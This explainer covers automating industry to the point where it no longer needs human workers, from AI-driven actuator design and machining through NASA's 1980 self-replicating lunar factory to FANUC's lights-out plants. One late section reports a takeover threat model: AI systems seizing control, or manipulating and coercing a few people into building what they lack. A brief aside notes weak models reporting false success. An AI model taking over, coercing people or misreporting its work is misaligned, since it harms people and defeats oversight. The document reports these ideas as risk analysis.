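# Closing the loop between AI design and physical manufacturing: what would make machine-driven industry independent of human labour

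## The steps of the loop and the thresholds for doing without people

An industrial loop begins with a design for a machine. A factory makes the machine, tests measure its performance, and the results shape the next design. Engineers have automated parts of this cycle for decades, using software to search for better shapes, computer-controlled machine tools to cut metal, and robot arms to weld and lift. AI systems built on language models have recently begun to make some of the engineering decisions between these steps. In a closed loop, test results would lead to the next design, and that design to a new machine, without a person deciding or handling anything.

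Whether industry could run without people is a different question from how many jobs machines can do. A factory may need very few people and still stop within a day if they leave. This difference shows up even in making a single component.

### One joint of a robot

Each joint of a walking robot contains an actuator, which combines a motor, its gears and the electronics that drive it. Motors spin fast but produce little torque (turning force), as Denain and Rivière (2026) explain in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*. A set of gears called a reducer trades speed for torque so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid (a robot with a roughly human form) typically contains 20 to 40 reducers. According to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, actuators are by far the largest cost in a humanoid, and their suppliers are among the least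 developed in its supply chain.

Huang, Dong and Zhao (2026), in *Task-Oriented Co-Design and Optimization of Geared Actuators for Robotic Applications*, took one such actuator through most of the loop. They first specified the torque and speed it needed by simulating a commercial humanoid, the Unitree G1, as it walked fast, climbed stairs and jumped, and recording the loads on its knees and hips. Fast walking peaked at 103 newton-metres and 16.6 radians per second, stair climbing at 109 and 14.3, and jumping at 139 and 20.1. Software produced these numbers, but the researchers picked the three motions, chose to design for jumping, and reduced the robot to a single leg on a vertical guide to keep the problem manageable. These choices are judgements about what the machine is for, which measurement cannot settle, and different ones would have led to a different joint.

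The design search then ran by itself. It set more than 20 variables, including the motor's geometry and windings, the tooth counts of the gears and the torque that the leg applies during a jump. A full magnetic simulation of every candidate would have taken too long, so the researchers fitted a quick approximation for each of seven motor layouts, using 1,000 sampled designs per layout. For each combination of motor layout and gear type, an evolutionary algorithm produced 30 generations of 48 candidates, looking for designs that no other candidate beat on both jump height and torque per kilogram. This kind of search produces a set of designs that trade one measure against the other, and a person still has to choose which one to build.

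Language models can now take over more of the design work than that. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra a magnesium stent, a mesh tube that a balloon expands inside an artery. The model could adjust about 1,650 values of the part's geometry and had 15 simulations of about two hours each. It cut the researchers' chosen strain measure by 32%, at a cost of $19 in model calls and with no human intervention during the session. An established industrial optimiser with the same budget improved the original design by a tenth and then stalled. However, a person still wrote the simulation set-up, because weaker models accept wrong set-ups and report success, and the model could change only geometry already defined as adjustable values.

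That first limit is the more worrying one for a loop without people. *Mechanical Engineering Skills* (2026), which presents a library of engineering procedures for AI agents, describes the whole profession as a chain of small, checkable steps, which partly explains why agents do well at it. But the results depend on the quality of the checks. *Can It Actually Work?* (2026), a study of agents that turn vague requests into working mechanisms, attributes the difficulty to the tests, which have to reflect both what the user wanted and how the particular mechanism delivers it. An agent that misreads the request can write a test for the wrong thing and pass it.

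A finished design must be turned into a program before a machine tool can make the part. For a milled part, such as a joint's housing, a programmer chooses the cutting operations and their order, the cutters, the speeds and the sides from which to approach the block, then generates the cutter's path and checks it. Researchers have tried to automate this planning for decades, but according to *MillBill* (2026) it still relies on human experts. The MillBill system uses a mid-sized language model to make the choices and ordinary algorithms to handle the geometry. On 100 test parts, it brought 97.4% of the target surface within 0.1 mm of the design, against 94.3% for GPT-6 Astra writing its own code. Most of that lead came from the algorithms, which reached 97.0% without a language model. All of these scores come from a simulation that calculates which points the moving cutter sweeps through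 and would not detect a workpiece bending in its clamp.

Robot wrists and other cramped joints often use a strain wave gear, whose central part, the flexspline, is a steel cup thin enough to flex as it works. *Flexspline machining for harmonic reducers*, an account of the process by the machine-tool maker EMAG, gives wall thicknesses of less than a millimetre and a permitted wobble of 5 micrometres. Even a light grip distorts the cup and spoils the teeth, so a hydraulic mandrel has to hold it by expanding evenly inside it. The blank is turned, hardened, put in a liquid-nitrogen bath, turned again, tempered in oil and honed in the bore before a machine cuts the teeth. It is then deburred and cleaned. Some sizes need custom cutters, which the factory must develop with the toolmaker. The planetary gears in Huang's actuator are sturdier, but EMAG's *Precision components for humanoid robots* still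 lists tooth cutting, case hardening and hard finishing for gears of that type. Once a line like this is running, the machines do the cutting, and people mostly work on setup. They fit the right mandrel and cutter, measure the first pieces, correct the program, and do it again when the part changes.

Assembly has depended on people even more. *Producing high-precision products through a process of processing and measurements*, a profile published by Japan's space agency, JAXA, describes the main plant of Harmonic Drive Systems, then a leading maker of strain wave gears. The plant made 40,000 units a month, and workers built most of them by hand. A skilled engineer measured each piece, worked on it further and measured again until it was right. The profile is undated, but it appeared when Curiosity was the newest rover on Mars, so it is no guide to how the best plants work today. The reason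 for such care remains, however. *Research on the Axial Assembly Stress and Fatigue Life* (Du, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports fatigue tests on these gears, run to find out how small positioning errors during assembly affect their working life and efficiency. Such a fault may leave the factory unnoticed and surface months later.

The next step for Huang's joint was physical testing. The researchers first ran the bare motor against a load and a torque sensor. It gave 6.8% less torque per ampere than the model had predicted, and its unloaded speed was 12.1% lower. The finished actuator weighed 0.729 kg instead of 0.689 kg. In the test leg, at twice its rated torque, it produced a jump of 0.840 m, 16.6% short of the 1.008 m in the model. A widely used commercial actuator reached 0.750 m on the same rig at twice its own rated torque, so the new design was still an improvement. Measurement is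 fairly easy to automate. The stand in *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (2025), a paper on an open-source robot, uses a second actuator as a brake to hold the speed constant while two load cells measure the torque.

Interpreting the readings is harder. When Huang and colleagues put the measured motor values into their model, these explained 10.9 percentage points of the shortfall, and the extra weight explained another 0.4. They attribute the remaining 5.3 points to unmodelled effects in the transmission, the control and the guide on which the leg slides. These causes call for different responses. Friction in the guide is a fault of the test rig, and an optimiser that attributed the friction to the joint would redesign the wrong part. The researchers plan to build another actuator from their set of computed candidates, and they had already revised the design software after choosing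 the first. The results did therefore shape the next design, but people, not machines, fed them back into the design process.

### Behind the factory

The loop also needs activities that keep it going, the first of which is maintenance. Mechanics who install, maintain and repair industrial machinery held 530,800 jobs in the United States in 2023, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected growth of 15% over the following decade, much faster than the average occupation. According to the Department of Energy's *Career Map*, they find faults by consulting manuals and watching the machine closely, and may use computerised diagnostics or vibration analysis. They often need years of training and experience before they can diagnose every problem they meet. Many also weld, and they use lathes and grinders, so repairing one machine involves several others.

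The next step is to supply materials and energy. The flexspline needs a high-strength alloy steel, the motor needs copper and magnets, and every step needs electricity. The loop also needs new machine tools. The gear-cutting machines that EMAG sells for flexsplines have a base of polymer concrete to damp vibration, water-cooled motors that drive the spindles directly, and control software that cancels small irregularities in those motors. So the machine that makes precision parts for robot joints itself depends on precision drives made in another factory. Closure measures this dependence. It is the share of its own parts, materials, energy and instructions that a productive system makes for itself, and it is the central quantity in NASA's 1980 design for a factory that copies itself.

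There are many proposals for using AI in these steps. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, covers agents for research and design, production, testing, business management, and maintenance. Even with an agent in every department, the loop is not closed if each agent leaves some of the work to a person. Two calculations show how much that remaining work matters.

### The arithmetic of almost full automation

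Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and machines come to do 95 of them instantly. Five hours of human work remain. The job now runs 20 times faster, and no further improvement in the machines will make it 21. More generally, if people keep a share *h* of the original time and machines speed up the rest by a factor *s*, the whole job speeds up by

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If the human share *h* is 5%, machines that are ten times faster give a 6.9-fold gain, and infinitely fast ones give a 20-fold gain. If *h* falls to 1%, the maximum gain rises to 100-fold.

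A twentyfold gain would transform any industry, but output would still depend on the number of people available. Even if a company ran many such jobs at once, each would need its own five hours of human work, and without people none would finish.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job, hire a person for the rest, and then scale up the whole system. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published conversation with Cotra, he points out that for most tasks a simple machine bolted to the floor is cheaper and sturdier than a humanoid and can do most of the work, provided that somebody sets the box of parts next to it. This approach is profitable, and nothing about it forces companies to automate the last 1%.

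A long production run will often need human help even if each step rarely fails. If a run has 1,000 steps and each succeeds 99.9% of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. For 99% of runs to finish without help, each step could fail only about once in 100,000 attempts, a hundred times less often than in this example.

This calculation assumes that failures are independent and that machines cannot recover from them. Neither is quite true of real factories. Failures cluster, since one worn cutter can spoil many parts in a row, and this leaves more runs with no failures at all. Recovery makes a larger difference. If machines fix nine out of ten of their own failures, they need help with only one step in 10,000, and about 90% of runs finish without a person. It therefore makes sense to focus on the intervention rate, meaning how often a person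 must step in per hour, per unit made or per experiment, more than on the reliability of each step.

Robots are also weak at recovering from problems outside their routine, such as a jammed feeder or a part lying the wrong way up. The research group Epoch AI finds that robot demonstrations rarely show machines handling new objects, surroundings and tasks. Most show a robot tuned for one task in one setting. Epoch AI considers this the main bottleneck to wider use, ahead of speed, although robots typically work 3 to 10 times more slowly than people. One stoppage a month would be a superb record for a plant with a technician on call, but if there are no technicians anywhere, the first fault that the machines cannot fix or work around may be permanent.

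### Thresholds that remove the people

If a small remainder of human work can stall everything, a measure of independence has to cover what happens when nobody is there to do that work. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, bases her definitions on this case. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), she asks the reader to imagine that every human suddenly drops dead. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, robots and factories that support them, that could then go on making more copies of itself indefinitely.

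The essay, which appeared in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, describes the work involved. Just to keep running, the AI systems would have to direct robots that maintain, repair and eventually replace the power supply and the buildings around the chips. They might run some additional copies of themselves at first by making their software more efficient. To add more after that, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips, put up buildings and generate more electricity. In the long run they would need substitutes for whatever ran short, and protection against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

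Capability alone does not meet this definition. An AI system might be able to run a power station with robots, but if people still do that work and the robots do not exist, the grid may fail before they can be built. Cotra regards this as an advantage, since she expects companies to automate quickly once they can. Anyone who doubts that has a real disagreement with her about the future, and the definition makes that disagreement explicit.

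Self-sufficiency is a single point that would take a lot of work to reach. A later post in Planned Obsolescence sets out three thresholds that cover progress before and after that point and can apply to any sector of the economy. Cotra explains them with farming. If every person who works in agriculture were removed, ploughs, seed drills and combine harvesters would stand idle and output would fall by 100%, as it would have in the year 1000. She holds that the same is true of every major sector today. If the machines were removed instead, yields would probably fall by well over 90%. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other.

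Adequacy is the first point at which removing people would no longer stop production entirely, because machines alone could produce something, however slowly and badly. Parity is the first point at which removing the AI systems would slow the sector more than removing the people. People may still be better at many important subtasks then. Supremacy is the first point at which removing the people would raise productivity. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a person paired with a strong program makes its play worse unless they defer to it on every move.

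Let *P* be the share of output that would be lost without people and *A* the share that would be lost without AI systems. Adequacy means that *P* is below 100%, parity that *A* is greater than *P*, and supremacy that *P* is negative. Parity cannot come before adequacy, because *A* cannot be greater than *P* while *P* is 100%.

Output per worker does not show how close a plant is to doing without people. Suppose two plants each employ ten people and make a million joints a year. The workers at the first handle rare orders and refine the schedule, while those at the second change worn cutters. Without its workers, the first plant would carry on, but the second would stop as soon as its cutters were blunt. Similarly, a handful of people with machines can now farm land that once took a village to work, yet farming has still not reached adequacy. Running unattended for a night is not enough evidence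 either, because a lights-out factory, one with no people on the production floor, may be using blanks that somebody loaded in the evening. A fair test has to last long enough for the stocks to run out and the machines to wear.

Nobody runs such a test, which is a weakness of the scheme. Cotra's post in Planned Obsolescence concedes that no company would hand its AI research over to AI systems when they could barely manage it, so the first threshold could pass unseen. Manufacturers have even less reason to try. A sector's boundaries are also hard to draw. A joint factory could nominally reach adequacy while buying steel, electricity and cutters from industries that still rely on human workers. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation between Cotra and Lee, said she found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. Cotra's answer depends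 heavily on a prediction that general-purpose robots would take on the thousands of minor supporting tasks that nobody has a reason to automate one by one.

### A few people with earpieces

Cotra also proposes a weaker milestone, which may arrive well before self-sufficiency. At that point, an AI population would rely on only a thousand people, none with any special skill. They would wear head cameras and earpieces, and the AI systems would supply the judgement and expertise and tell them what to do. In making a joint, the AI systems would choose the specification and diagnose faults, while a person could still fit a cutter or free a jammed part without needing to know why.

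Lee accepts that such an arrangement would be possible long before robots can do everything, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way. He disputes how few people it would need. Cotra has in mind millions of robots, with people doing only the few tasks that robots cannot. Lee replies that those tasks are everywhere, including in mines and forests, up telephone poles, and in the crawl spaces where technicians connect cables. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there for the 1% of the work that the robot cannot do. He guesses that tens of millions of people would be needed, but admits he does not know the figure. He adds that if a thousand workers were enough, the AI systems could get by with poor robots that break down every week, and would hardly need the people.

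The objection seems right for an economy that makes everything people now buy, but it is weaker against one that makes only chips, power and robots. Neither side has counted what such an economy would need. Cotra would like somebody to map the whole chain and track how many people it needs. Her own guess for today is also tens of millions.

### What depends on the threshold

Full automation matters partly because it could make physical goods very cheap and plentiful. As long as people do some share of every job, their number limits how much an economy can make, and their wages set a floor under its prices. Once that share is zero, machines, materials and energy set the limit, and machines can make more machines. The speed of this change depends on how fast a fully automated economy could grow.

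*Liberty by Design*, an essay on automation and tyranny, argues that armies, companies and governments need human labour, so people can bring an institution down by leaving it, and that most soldiers would refuse an order to fire on civilians. An automated army would remove that check on whoever commands it. In the Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra expects that once AI reaches supremacy in the production of AI, from mines and power plants to chips, people will be worse than useless at any physical contest with a measurable outcome. Every country would then depend on an entirely automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they tried.

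The last reason is survival. AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would not survive either, because nobody would be left to keep the power on. Past the threshold, human extinction would no longer be self-defeating for them, but the danger could begin earlier. Cotra's essay in Planned Obsolescence allows that AI systems might seize control while they still depended on people for key physical tasks, and might manipulate or coerce people into building what they lacked. She therefore asks whether AI needs a million people or a thousand, since it could find a few hundred or a few thousand who were willing or could be coerced.

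## NASA's 1980 design for a factory that copies itself

An industry that ran without human workers would have to replace its own worn-out machines, and to grow it would have to build extra ones. In the summer of 1980, NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education brought researchers to the University of Santa Clara in California, where one team designed a lunar factory to do both. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) published the design in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. The design's logic came from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked out in the 1940s how a machine could build a copy of itself.

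### Following the description and copying it

There are two old objections to a machine that copies itself. The first is that a machine tool is usually more complicated than the things it makes, so each generation should be simpler than the last. The second is that a machine that builds from a plan would seem to need a plan that contains a copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on without end.

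Von Neumann's answer, in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1951), is a machine with three parts. It sits in a reservoir where about a dozen kinds of elementary component float in large numbers. Part A, the constructor, takes a description of any machine and assembles that machine from the components. Part B copies descriptions without acting on them. Part C, the controller, makes A build the machine described and B copy the description, then inserts the copy into the new machine and releases it.

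The three parts together form D, which holds a description of D. A builds a second D from the description, B copies the description, and C puts the copy inside the second D. The result is identical to the original, including the description. This avoids an endless regress because the description covers only D, not itself, and C adds the copy after the second D is built.

This is why the machine has to use its description twice. It follows the description to build a new machine, and it copies the description so that the new machine can reproduce too. In *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, Pesavento describes a version on a grid of cells that uses one tape in both ways. Living cells do something similar with DNA, which they translate into proteins and separately replicate.

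The scheme can also make other products. If the description covers both D and another machine F, the constructor builds a copy of itself and an F. An error in the part that describes F changes the product but leaves reproduction intact, while an error in the part that describes D usually ends the line of copies. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-copying machines, the idea of using such a machine as a general-purpose manufacturer first appears here. Redesign would enter an industrial loop through the description, since every later generation inherits changes to it.

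Von Neumann did not explain where the components would come from, and a factory on the Moon would have to start with soil. Freitas and Gilbreath illustrate the problem with a row of robots that are complete except for one fuse each. The first robot plugs a fuse into its neighbour and has, in a sense, reproduced, but whoever made the robots did all the difficult work.

### A hundred tonnes on the Moon

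The team's factory starts as a 100-tonne seed, which unfolds into a disc 120 metres across. Mining robots dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around it. Chemical plants separate the minerals and extract the useful elements, partly with hydrofluoric acid. The fabrication sector casts parts in basalt, aluminium, magnesium and iron, and finishes the precise ones with lasers. Assembly robots turn the parts into machines and inspect them. Mobile robots then install the machines at the edge of the disc, so the factory and its roof of solar cells grow outwards.

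| Subsystem | Estimated mass in the seed (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Radio beacons for navigation | 1.0 |
| Paving robots | 12.0 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1–20.4 |
| Assembly robots, warehouse and transport | 2.1–3.2 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4.0 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | 22.0 |
| Total | 63.1–145.6 |

These figures, from Freitas and Gilbreath, are rough. The team chose 100 tonnes before adding up the parts. That was roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed, and NASA's former administrator had used the figure in speeches. It also lay between earlier estimates of 15 to 107 tonnes for factories that copy only part of themselves and 433 tonnes for a self-copying space probe. The team chose the replication time of one year in much the same way. For parts fabrication, the high estimate is about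 150 times the low one. The estimates therefore show only that a 100-tonne seed is not obviously absurd. The team claimed no more than that, calling the estimates crude and the design a proof of principle.

The description of the fabrication sector sets electronics aside for separate treatment. The estimates give a figure of 3,000 kg for electronics in brackets, apparently the mass of the equipment, and the lower total adds up without it.

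The study measures replication in working years, and its growth table counts two calendar years for each one, presumably because a solar-powered factory stops during the two-week lunar night. The seed spends its first working year unpacking while five paving robots melt soil into a floor of basalt slabs. After that, each factory makes one copy per working year, so there would be 512 factories ten working years after landing. If all the factories pooled their effort on one copy at a time, there would be about 12,400, with an output of over a million tonnes a year. Freitas and Zachary (1981), in a conference paper on the same design, write that this output would be reached after "just ten years", but by the study's table it would take twenty calendar years.

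In the fully autonomous version, robots and the central computer choose the exact site, then build, run and repair the factory. The team expected people on Earth to keep the design work, using remote control to improve or reorganise later factories as human requirements changed, so turning performance results into new designs would still depend on them. The team also allowed for versions with more human labour. Workers on Earth could operate the machines directly or supervise a computer that handled routine tasks, or people could live in the factory and help it reproduce.

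Freitas and Gilbreath thought it highly unlikely that people would disappear from industrial production on Earth in the near term. They expected people to keep deciding what to make, and to keep doing the tasks that proved harder to automate than expected, because using people for those tasks would be cheaper. Forty-five years later, Timothy B. Lee similarly expects companies to leave the last few per cent of a job to people.

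### What closure requires

Freitas and Gilbreath divide closure, a factory's ability to supply itself, into three kinds. Matter closure means the factory can handle and transform materials in every way needed to build itself. Energy closure means it can generate enough power, in the right form. Information closure means it can direct and control every process. A factory that workers on Earth steer by remote control might have matter and energy closure but lack information closure.

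Matter closure has two layers. For parts closure, the factory must make every component of its machines, down to the screws. For materials closure, it must also produce every element, alloy and process chemical that those parts need. At each layer, it must make every kind of part or material in sufficient quantity and fast enough to finish the copy on time. Sunlight and ore do not count as imports, because the factory collects them itself.

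The team proposed to test these requirements one at a time on Earth. In the first phase, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from supplied parts and load the copy with its program, and the copy would have to do the same. In the second, the robot would assemble other products too. In the third, it would receive only bars, sheets and ingots, so it would need machines to make parts, and would have to make the parts of those machines as well. In the fourth, it would receive only ores and soil. The team expected the third phase to be much harder than the first two, and the fourth to be the hardest.

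Storing the seed's description was never likely to be the obstacle, though somebody would still have to write it. The study estimated that the description would take up about 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory stick.

*Self-Replicating Systems* (Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, 1980), a companion NASA study, also considers whether the list of necessary machines would go on for ever. As Freitas and Gilbreath report its argument, some finite set of machines can make every machine in the set, because all existing machines break down into a finite number of parts, a finite number of operations makes those parts, and a still smaller number of machines performs the operations.

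The conclusion is true but weak, since the set might be as large as the world's industry. Size depends on how many additional parts each part demands. Suppose that making each part in a design requires, on average, *r* new parts that the design does not yet include. Those parts require more in turn, and a list of *n* parts grows to

*n* + *rn* + *r*²*n* + … = *n* / (1 − *r*).

If *r* is 0.5, the list doubles. At 0.9 it grows tenfold, and at 1 or above it grows without limit. Freitas and Gilbreath accept that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy. Earth's economy shows that closure is possible at a very large scale with people working in it, but not whether a 100-tonne factory could achieve it without them.

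### The last few per cent

The team could calculate closure for raw materials more exactly. For each element, it compared what the factory needs with what the soil contains. If an element makes up a share *O* of the factory's mass and a share *I* of the soil, and the chemical plant recovers a share *E* of what is there, the factory must process

*R* = *O* / (*E* × *I*)

kilograms of soil for each kilogram of factory. The study assumed 93% recovery. Soil from the lunar plains is 13.2% iron, so a factory that was half iron would need about 4 kg of soil per kilogram to obtain it. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million. If the factory were just 1% copper, it would need about 750 kg of soil per kilogram.

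The rarest element therefore determines how much soil the factory must dig. With the 84 elements that American industry consumed in the 1970s, in the same proportions, full closure would take 2,984 kg of soil per kilogram of factory. The team's own design used 18 elements and needed 45 kg. In every case in the study, 2 to 14 kg was enough to pass 90% closure, but going from there to full closure multiplied the amount of soil by between ten and a thousand. A designer can avoid much of this extra digging by leaving out rare elements, as the team did, if common ones can do the same jobs.

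The other half of the problem is precision, which no choice of elements solves. Studies of manufacturing in space had found that 90% to 96% closure was attainable. Engineers called the remaining 4% to 10% "vitamin parts", which were typically light and difficult to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Those studies dealt with particular products rather than factories that copy themselves, so the 96% figure may be too high for the lunar factory. The National Space Society's website has a design for a plant in space that would make components for solar power satellites. Of its output of about 100,000 tonnes a year, roughly 4,400 tonnes would come from Earth, because the Moon lacks the material or the component is too difficult to make in space.

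These parts, which have a high *r* in the formula above, come last because making them takes a great deal of equipment relative to their weight. A bearing may weigh a few grams, but making it requires hard steel, grinding machines, and gauges more accurate than the bearing itself. Chips are the extreme case. *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?*, which returns to the lunar factory, requires such a factory to make all its components and all the tools that make them. Replacing 4 tonnes of imports might therefore mean adding far more than 4 tonnes of machinery, which would need its own bearings, instruments and chips.

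Imports are small for a single copy but add up as the factories multiply. A 100-tonne factory with 96% closure by mass must import 4 tonnes for each copy. Ten doublings turn one factory into 1,024, and the 1,023 copies need 4,092 tonnes of imports, about 41 times the mass of the original seed. About half of that, 2,048 tonnes, is needed for the last doubling.

Higher closure delays the problem but does not remove it. At 99% closure, the same ten doublings need 1,023 tonnes of imports, and at 99.9% they need about 102 tonnes. But imports double along with the factories, so cutting the imported share tenfold allows only about 3.3 more doublings before imports are as large as before. At one doubling per working year, that takes a little over three working years.

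The percentage is also a poor measure of whether the factory could run alone. Without the missing 4%, the other 96 tonnes of a copy might be useless, with no controls and no bearings for its shafts. The missing parts are light and so easy to stockpile, and 400 tonnes of them would be enough for a hundred copies if none were used for repairs. The existing factories would also need the stock to replace failed chips and bearings, however, so it would supply fewer copies than that.

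### A partial copier and a staged industry

RepRap, an open-source 3D printer that the engineer Adrian Bowyer began developing at the University of Bath in 2005, brought a small part of self-replication into ordinary workshops. The printer makes many of the plastic parts for another printer. A person buys the motors, electronics, metal rods and plastic filament, then assembles and adjusts the new printer. This is almost the reverse of the NASA team's first phase, in which a robot would make no parts and do all the assembly. RepRap also shows how much closure depends on what one counts, since printed brackets can make up much of the parts list even though the printer makes none of its own motors or circuits.

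Later lunar plans called for a smaller seed. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a review by Freitas and Ralph Merkle, includes a plan to launch only two robots, a small furnace, moulds, mirrors and solar panels, weighing 5 to 10 tonnes in all. The full factory would then be built under remote control.

Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) worked out a plan of this kind in more detail in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*. They argue that a seed able to copy itself completely would be too heavy to launch, and that one that always imported its chips would soon become too expensive to supply. Their seed, which cannot copy itself, instead builds a second generation of cruder machines from poor materials, something like the equipment of the 1700s. Each later generation makes better machines until the industry catches up with Earth's.

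Electronics come late in this sequence. The first generation arrives as complete machines, and the second receives finished electronics boxes from Earth. The third makes its own circuit boards but imports the chips. The fourth builds large equipment such as lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, and the fifth is the first to make chips. Human control also decreases with each stage. People operate the early generations remotely and closely supervise the fourth, and the sixth is almost fully autonomous.

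This order keeps imports small, because most of the growth comes after the industry has stopped needing them. In the model, 12 tonnes landed over about 20 years lead to 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. With faster manufacturing and 41 tonnes landed, the result is up to 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 humanoids. An industry that grew to that size while importing a constant 4% of its mass would need about 1,600 tonnes of imports.

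Metzger and colleagues also drop the requirement that each factory be complete. One laboratory could make chips for the whole Moon, just as no town on Earth makes everything it uses. This improves on the 1980 design, which would need a small version of every plant in each copy. Only the industry as a whole has to achieve closure, and thousands of machines can share the heaviest equipment. However, a fault in the only chip laboratory could stop growth everywhere.

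The plan's weak point is labour, because it relies on robots that, after a couple more decades of progress, can build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. That ability is an assumption of the model, extrapolated from trends in robotics. Until then, people on Earth would supply the knowledge and operate many of the robots. The plan's low launch costs include neither that work nor the development of the technology.

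## Factories with no one on the floor: Fanuc, Philips, Xiaomi and Tesla's retreat

The plans for a lunar industry relied on robots that could run a factory by themselves. On Earth, some factories have run without anyone on the floor since the 1980s, but only for limited stretches. According to *What is and why operate a lights-out factory*, an explainer from the British engineering institute TWI, workers at first loaded the machines at the end of the day shift and left them to finish. Later, automatic feeders kept the machines supplied so they could run longer. Such factories are called lights-out, but the term doesn't specify how long the machines can run alone or what people do when they come back.

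### Robots that build robots

FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots and machine-tool controllers, is the usual example of a company with no one on the factory floor, because it uses its own robots to make more robots. Since about 2003, articles have reported that its robots build about 50 others a day and can run unsupervised for up to a month. In 2026 the trade publication Industrial Automation India repeated the 30-day figure for FANUC's production lines, but added that people do the preventive maintenance, high-level programming and supervision.

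The month probably comes from the company's history. According to FANUC's *Integrated Report 2025* (2025), in 2002 the company put into practical use robot cells that could run unattended for 720 hours (30 days) without stopping. In FANUC's descriptions of its factories, a robot cell is a group of machine tools with robots that load and unload them, so the claim seems to be about cutting metal parts, not assembling finished robots. It also describes what the cells could do, not how often they ran that long. Many cutters would wear out in 720 hours, so the cells presumably held spares and changed them without help.

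The figure of 50 robots a day is out of date. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, reported in *FANUC produces 750,000th robot* that FANUC was making around 8,000 robots a month, or about 270 a day, and had capacity for 11,000 a month. The company has since produced its millionth robot.

Its machining factory at Tsukuba, which opened in 2018, shows what long unattended running takes. According to FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory*, robots pick raw workpieces out of a jumbled bin with an electromagnet or a vacuum hand. The workpieces then go to 13 cells, each with four to six machine tools and four to six robots. Cameras find each workpiece, and a motorised hand adjusts its grip to the size. After machining, a large robot holds the part while a small one removes the burrs (rough edges left by cutting). Driverless carts link the steps, and a conveyor carries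 the parts to the robot factory next door. FANUC regards preventing minor stoppages as the key to running the factory, so if a camera fails to find a workpiece, the system tries again instead of stopping.

At another factory, which makes motor parts, the company has automated some of the set-up work that people usually do. According to FANUC's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory*, this includes exchanging the jaws that grip a workpiece in a lathe and supplying the cutting fluid. An automated warehouse feeds the cells, which helps explain how they can keep running after they would have used up anything a worker could load in an evening.

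It is less clear whether final assembly runs without people. FANUC's *Corporate Profile* (2026) states that large numbers of its robots make robots in "automated assembly systems", and that the finished robots travel automatically to a test area, where they run continuously before a last inspection. It mentions no workers on that line but does not claim that there are none, nor does it explain who or what fits the cables inside the arms. FANUC gives more detail about its other products. Robots alone assemble the tool changers for its small machining centres, but people work on the spindles alongside collaborative robots, which are built to be safe near them. FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* describes workers and collaborative robots also sharing the heavy assembly of its injection moulding machines and wire-cutting machines.

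There are other signs of people. FANUC controls the temperature and humidity at Tsukuba partly to prevent heatstroke, and visual inspection and the inspection of screws are still difficult to automate there. *More Robots = More Jobs* (Anderson, 2014) describes an open day at the headquarters, which then had 20 factories and more than 2,700 robots. In one hall, Anderson saw rows of untended machines and a single worker, who was carrying what looked like cleaning or lubricating equipment. A tour for customers is poor evidence of how many people work there on an ordinary day, but it does suggest which jobs people still did.

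FANUC's workforce grew by 60% between 2016 and 2025, from 6,327 to 10,113, while sales rose by 28%. Many of these employees don't work on a production line. More than 2,300 service and support staff around the world answer customers' calls, visit their factories and manage spare parts, and FANUC has repaired over 2.1 million items. This support is part of the reason its robots can run unattended for a while.

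### Why the razor line needs so few people

Philips makes electric razors at Drachten in the Netherlands. According to popular accounts, the lines have 128 robots and only nine people, who check the quality at the end. China Daily's *Skilled work, without the worker* (2012) instead reported several dozen workers per shift, with three shifts a day, 365 days a year. That was about a tenth of the workforce at the company's plant in Zhuhai, China, which is a large saving in labour, but the factory still had people on every shift. The nine people may have been the staff of one line.

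The site has since become more automated, but it still employs many people. Omron (2017), a supplier of industrial automation, counted 200 robots there. Philips had 1,700 employees in Drachten when it announced that it would cut up to 400 jobs by the start of 2027, according to NL Times' *Philips announce plans to cut 400 jobs at Drachten factory*. Neither employment figure is good evidence about the razor lines, since the site also develops new products and makes toothbrushes, and the cuts followed a decision to move production of baby bottles and pacifiers elsewhere.

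The lines need few workers because engineers remove most of the variation in advance. A robot that repeats a programmed movement does not need to recognise a part if the part is always in the same place. Fixtures, which are holders shaped to fit the product, keep it in a known position during assembly. Feeders present loose parts one at a time, or spread them out under a camera that guides the robot's hand. Each station repeats the same few operations in the same order. Machines then check the result, so a bad part leaves the line before it can jam the next station.

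Assembly Magazine reports that robots with cameras pick parts from flexible feeders at Drachten. Adept, which supplied the robots, claimed that changing products required no new hardware, only a few minutes to teach the system the new parts. Industrial Automation India's *A Future-Proof Assembly Concept for High-End Razors*, a case study of the same equipment, adds that the type of razor could change every day.

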